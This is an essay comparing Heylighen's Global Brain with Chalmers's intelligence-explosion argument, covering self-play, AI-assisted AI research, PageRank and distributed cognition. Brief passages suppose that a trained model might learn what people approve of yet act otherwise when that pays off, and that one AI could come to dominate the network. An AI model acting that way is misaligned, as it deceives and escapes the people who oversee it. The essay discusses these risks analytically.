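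According to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025), some researchers define open-ended evolution as requiring only that a system keep producing new things, while others require complexity that can grow without a fixed upper bound. A machine that printed ever longer random numbers would satisfy a crude version of the weaker definition.

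### Closed to what?

Heylighen explains the stagnation with the theory of open systems. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby held that a system with fixed rules and no outside influence tends to settle into an equilibrium. The chemist Ilya Prigogine studied order that lasts only while energy flows through it, such as the regular pattern of currents in a pan of oil heated from below. The biologist Stuart Kauffman modelled genes as switches that turn one another on and off, and found that large networks of them could settle into short cycles. Heylighen concludes from their work that a system needs exchange with its surroundings to keep developing.

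A closed machine with fixed rules and a finite number of states must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. *PEPA* (2026) cites Adams and colleagues, who use this fact to define unbounded evolution. A system qualifies if its connection to an environment lets it go longer without repeating than an equivalent isolated system could.

This limit is far too high to constrain AI, though. A computer with only 300 bits of memory has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so it could run for an extremely long time without repeating itself. We can't infer from the eventual repetition how intelligent it might become first.

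"Closed" can also mean several things. A computer in a locked room still draws electricity, so Prigogine's work is no objection to it. A program that receives no new data is closed to information, but it can still work out things that nobody knew, just as centuries of play have not exhausted what follows from the rules of chess. A program closed to the physical world is the most limited, because reasoning alone cannot reveal how an untested alloy behaves.

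This last limit matters more for some subjects than for others. Improving a battery requires someone to build one, but a program can test changes to a learning algorithm on the computer it already runs on. AI design should therefore be among the subjects least harmed by isolation, at least until the program needs better chips or facts about the world.

The Earth is itself nearly isolated in that it receives little besides sunlight, yet evolution on it produced human intelligence. Heylighen could reply that the organisms had a varied planet to live on and were part of one another's surroundings. But if so, members of an isolated population can supply one another with novelty, and it is less clear why copies of a program couldn't. In *TerraLingua* (2026), researchers placed language-model agents in a shared world without an objective to see what they would develop. This is an imperfect test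 of isolation, since the models had already been trained on much of what people have written.

### Self-play

Games provide a cleaner test. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It started with the rules but no human games, and its first moves were random. Each improvement gave it a stronger opponent, and within a day it played all three games at a superhuman level.

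AlphaZero's success is strong evidence against the claim that a closed system can't get far. Its progress did slow down, as Heylighen would expect, but only well above the level of the best human players. It is weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, because AlphaZero got better at chess without getting better at designing programs, and people at DeepMind wrote its learning algorithm. Chess also has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, while much of what people want to do has neither.

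In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used self-play to train a language model. The model invents small programming puzzles, such as finding an input that makes a program produce a given output, and tries to solve them. The computer runs the code to check the answers. Training favours puzzles the model can solve some of the time, so the puzzles get harder as it improves. The model got better at coding and mathematics without using any problems set by people, and larger models gained more.

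Absolute Zero removes the need for humans to supply suitable tasks, which had seemed essential to many language models. The "zero" applies only to this stage of training, since the model had already learned from human writing. Its puzzles were also limited to ones a computer could check. The researchers had fixed in advance what would count as success, so the work doesn't show what a program would pursue if nobody had given it any values.

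### AI that helps to build AI

The most direct test yet of the proportionality thesis is happening at AI companies, which use their current models to develop the next ones. In 2010 Chalmers suggested that programming ability might amplify itself even if general intelligence did not, but he warned that other abilities might not grow with it.

Measuring the effect is difficult. METR (2026) reviewed the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found it inadequate. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, but the sample was small and the questions were coarse. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially.

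METR has since published its own *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. If better AI makes it easier to build better AI, models should improve faster as companies use them more in research. Such an acceleration would be evidence against the idea that the gains have already begun to shrink.

But it would come from a very open system, not the closed loop that Heylighen attacked. Anthropic's researchers choose projects and judge results, and the models train on new data and new chips. The work also involves buying electricity, hiring people and ordering chips. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that higher revenue pays for more computing power. By his figures, which leave out Google's Gemini, the leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the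 first part of 2026.

A defender of Chalmers can accept all this, since none of Chalmers's premises requires the AI to work alone. The harder question is whether each further increase in the pace of research will take more effort than the last, which we can't tell from one period of rapid progress.

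## The Web as a global brain

Heylighen expects superhuman intelligence to arise among all the people and machines that the Internet connects. AI companies work in much the same way on a smaller scale, with researchers, models, suppliers and customers building on one another's work rather than one program doing everything.

The idea of a global brain is older than the Web. Schneider (2024) begins a lecture with a passage from H. G. Wells's *World Brain* (1938), which imagines a store of all human knowledge that "need not be concentrated in any one single place". Heylighen and Goertzel, in *Francis Heylighen on the Emerging Global Brain*, credit Peter Russell with introducing the term "global brain" in his 1982 book of that name. Heylighen wrote one of the earliest papers on the subject, and in 1996 he founded an email list for scientists working on it.

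### Notebooks and navigators

The Global Brain combines two theories about where thinking happens, one of which is Clark and Chalmers's extended mind. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps a notebook of whatever he needs to remember. To visit a museum, he looks up the address, while another visitor remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for the other visitor, so it is part of his mind. Not every object qualifies, but Otto always has the notebook with him, finds things in it easily and trusts what he reads there. In his foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the Mind*, Chalmers makes the same claim about his iPhone, parts of which "have become parts of me".

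The other theory is distributed cognition, the view that several people, tools and records can carry out a piece of thinking together. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied it on a US Navy ship. Near land, one sailor on each side of the ship took the bearings of landmarks, a third wrote them down, and a fourth drew them as lines on a chart. The lines crossed at the ship's position, which the team had worked out although no one in it had done so alone.

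The Global Brain is more like the ship than Otto's notebook, because the notebook extends one person's mind, whereas no one person does the thinking on the ship. If Clark and Chalmers are right, a person with a search engine may have a larger mind than one without, but it doesn't follow that everyone with a search engine shares a single mind. In *Distributing Cognition* (2015), Clément Vidal tries to get from extended individual minds to a shared one. He argues that people keep moving functions of the brain into technology, including memory, navigation and reasoning, and that this is leading to a planetary intelligence.

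### Google search

Heylighen's main example is Google search. Billions of people have contributed to what it searches, and their links and clicks show which pages they prefer.

Google's original ranking method, PageRank, treats a link as a vote. A page divides its own score equally among the pages it links to, so a vote from a high-scoring page counts for more. Suppose that page A links to B and C, B links only to C, and C links only to A. If each starts with a third of the total score, the first round gives A 0.33, B 0.17 and C 0.50. After many rounds the scores settle at 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. (The real method adds a correction for pages that would otherwise trap the score.)

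These final scores are a fixed point, like the 1 that repeated square roots approach, and they would stay the same as long as the three links did. But people keep adding pages and links, which moves the fixed point. Heylighen thinks a self-improving program lacks this kind of openness. Clicks also provide feedback, because if most people skip the first result and choose the third, Google can move the third one up. Watson relied on human writing too, but it did not have a large public continually correcting it.

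The search engine example shows that a simple calculation can collect an enormous number of human judgements, but it is less convincing as an example of intelligence. Links measure popularity, which is a poor guide to truth, and people who want a page to rank highly can create links to it. A search engine also leaves most of the problem to the user, who has to think of the question and work out what to do with the answer. It is also less distributed than it looks, since one company decides how to count the links.

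### Where values come from

Google can rely on its users to decide what is worth finding, but Heylighen doubts that an isolated AI could decide this for itself. An agent without values cannot tell what matters, so it has no reason to follow one line of thought rather than another. Mathematics, for example, contains infinitely many theorems, and almost all of them are dull. People get their values from culture, from experience, and from evolution, which made them care about food, pain and one another, but an isolated AI has none of these sources.

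Chalmers treats a lack of values as a possible resource limitation, but only for an AI without a rich environment, because he finds no other reason in Heylighen's paper to expect an AI to lack values.

It is unclear where the objection fits in Chalmers's argument. In 2010, Chalmers divided defeaters into unfavourable circumstances and insufficient motivation. An AI that could design a better successor but didn't want to would lack motivation, which Chalmers already allows for with the words "absent defeaters". Heylighen would do better to say that an AI without values *couldn't* design a better successor, because much of design is choosing which of countless possible changes to try. That would threaten the argument itself. Chalmers admits in a footnote that the line between these cases is blurry, and that a resource limitation might fall on either side of it.

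His reply also doesn't explain what connects the things a system encounters with the goals it pursues. A rich environment isn't enough, since a security camera on a busy street has one but has no values. In current language models, training makes this connection. The models first learn from human writing, which is full of praise, blame and advice. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, describe every parameter of such a model as "a compressed residue of communicative exchange". Developers then commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Evans and colleagues liken this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of AI agents.

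Heylighen was right that a model's values would have to come from people, but it can acquire some without evolving or growing up among them. It may not hold them firmly, though, and may learn what people approve of but still do something else when that gets a better result.

### An alternative to the Singularity, or a route to it?

Heylighen has other reasons for expecting the network to stay ahead. It has far more bandwidth than any single system because it takes in information through billions of people and their instruments. Those people also provide its embodiment, which avoids the slow work of building robots. As a single AI improves, the network can improve too, so the gap need not shrink.

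Bandwidth is lower inside the network, because people take in a great deal through their senses but can pass on only what they say, write or show. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, note that copies of an AI can share their memories exactly, and that similar systems can even share the changes made by training. They also cite Neil Lawrence's argument that the narrow channel between people is partly an advantage, because it forces them to think in abstractions. More bandwidth does not automatically mean more intelligence. Heylighen's point about embodiment is stronger, but a single AI that can ask people to do things also has access to their bodies.

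Chalmers could also accept much of Heylighen's picture. Chalmers's 2010 article allows for people who become more intelligent through brain implants or technology outside the head. He sets the human baseline at current standards and stipulates that technologically extended minds count as artificial, so those that are intelligent enough are AI+. Heylighen's network of people and computers might then satisfy the second premise, and Chalmers would expect it to produce AI++.

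Chalmers and Heylighen disagree about what happens to the people. Chalmers suspects that enhancement with a biological core would be "at best a first stage in an intelligence explosion". He reasons that brain tissue is slow and the brain's architecture may limit what it can understand, so at some point either the biological core would be discarded or entirely new systems would replace it. Heylighen thinks removing the people would deprive the network of its bodies and the source of its values.

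Chalmers's reply to the economist Robin Hanson raises a problem of timing. Hanson thought the conclusion of the Singularity argument too weak to be significant, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce AI++ anyway. Chalmers answered that average scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in 300 years, which might be enough for AI+ but is nowhere near the difference between a human and a mouse. He thought economic and cultural growth more powerful, but saw little reason to expect it to raise a community's intelligence that much within centuries. According to Hanson, the last increase of that size took 100,000 years.

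Heylighen expects faster change than Hanson does. In *Return to Eden*, Heylighen (2013) predicts that within a few decades the Global Brain will have practical versions of the divine attributes. He expects it, for instance, to know everything needed to solve people's problems and to provide any product or service at negligible cost. He bases this on present trends, so he has to explain why they should achieve in decades what previously took culture tens of thousands of years.

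Computing is the obvious candidate for a speed-up. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of algorithms, is growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 10 billion in ten years. For every copy of a model that can run today, there could then be more copies than there are people. But a speed-up from computing makes the human part of the network look less important, as Chalmers would expect.

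*Return to Eden* appeared in a 2015 collection, followed by Vidal's chapter on the Global Brain. In *Dialogue 11.1* (2015), a discussion published with that chapter, Vidal's critic accepts that a benevolent Global Brain could plausibly organize the world, but sees no strong argument that this is likely. The critic says individual AI systems might become superintelligent and "dominant before such a richly flourishing Global Brain emerges".

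Heylighen would presumably answer that an individual system couldn't become superintelligent. But his argument concerns isolated systems, and a company that wants a dominant AI has no reason to isolate it. It can train the AI on the Web, connect it to millions of users, and still keep control of it.

### One model against the network

Mathematics offers a test of whether the gap is closing. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points, with neighbours one unit apart, has 180 such pairs. Some other arrangements have more, but Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. For any power of *n* above 1, such as *n* to the power 1.01, the number of pairs would stay below that power once *n* was large enough.

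Mathematicians worked on the conjecture for decades without settling it. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved it, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026), and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Genewein and colleagues list other successes, such as a proof that a version of the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

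Whether this counts against Heylighen's claim depends on whether the network includes the AI. If it does, the network can never fall behind, because it can do whatever the AI can do. The claim is then safe but fairly empty, and it is no objection to Chalmers, because his superintelligence could be part of the network. If the network means everyone and everything except the AI, the claim is a real prediction, and it failed on the unit distance problem, because the model did what the mathematical community, with its journals, computers and Web, had not.

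One problem doesn't settle the general question. Very few people were working on it, and AI is strongest at tasks like proofs, which other mathematicians can check. Still, the gap has clearly shrunk in this area.

Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence in a way that suits Heylighen's argument. Chalmers compares AI++ with the most intelligent individual, but they require a system to exceed large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. For example, it should outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They also allow one superintelligence to consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so a "single AI" in this sense would itself be a network, though one without people.

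They also consider a stricter definition, under which an AI is superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. This would directly measure Heylighen's gap. They decide against it, partly because it encourages the mistaken idea that such an AI would not need people. Even if people could no longer contribute any useful thinking, the AI would still need them to produce things that people find worthwhile. Heylighen could agree, although this leaves people as the network's customers rather than its brain cells.

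### Rival or part?

Like other language models, the OpenAI model learned much from what people in the network had written, but this alone doesn't make it part of the Global Brain. Distributed cognition requires the parts to keep affecting one another, as the sailors did. A chess player who learned from other people's games and now plays alone is not thinking together with those people.

By this test, a model is part of the network when it searches the Web or gets corrections from users, but while it works through a proof offline it is only a product of the network. The unit distance proof became part of the network when the nine mathematicians read it.

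An AI that is part of the global brain could still compete with the rest of it. A company is part of the economy but competes with other companies for customers, and occasionally one comes to dominate a whole market. An AI could likewise gain control of much of the network while depending on it for information.

The AI researcher Goertzel expects early AI systems to join groups of people in the network, and he expects the network, rather than any individual AI, to become superintelligent. But IEET's *General Artificial Intelligence and the Global Brain* (2013) suggests that one AI, or a community of them, could serve as the network's "central conscious theater" and give it more unified goals. That AI or community would have a great deal of power over the rest of the network, and whoever chose its goals would largely choose the Global Brain's goals.

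### Societies of agents

Evans and colleagues, who work at Google, come closest to Heylighen among recent writers. They expect an intelligence explosion that is "plural, social", and entangled with people, rather than one giant mind improving itself. They say earlier explosions also came from new ways of thinking together. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing made institutions possible. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, but Evans and colleagues consider the system he worked in functionally more intelligent than he was.

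Evans and colleagues find something similar inside individual models. When models such as DeepSeek-R1 reason about hard problems, they produce something like a debate, with different voices questioning and correcting one another. This behavior appeared when developers rewarded the models only for accurate answers, and experiments that encouraged it confirmed that it helps. Evans and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning is social. It also suggests that a single model can have some of the benefits of a society without belonging to one. But the voices all come from the same training, so although they can catch one another's mistakes, they can't provide information from outside it, as members of a real group with different experiences can.

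Evans and colleagues differ most from Heylighen on who makes up the network. They expect eight billion people to interact with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. Even one trillion would be 125 for every person. Most of the minds would be non-biological, so people would do a small share of the thinking, however much their values mattered. The result would be the kind of network Heylighen predicted, with the shrinking biological core that Chalmers predicted.

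Evans and colleagues are also less trusting than Heylighen. They think good behaviour will depend on institutions, with defined roles like those of a judge and a jury, and on AI systems that check one another. *Return to Eden* adds benevolence to the Global Brain's other divine attributes, so it would aim at the greatest happiness for the greatest number. Heylighen does warn of dangers on the way, including failures that spread through a tightly connected world and "psychological parasites" that make people lose touch with reality. He proposes a "global immune system" against such dangers.
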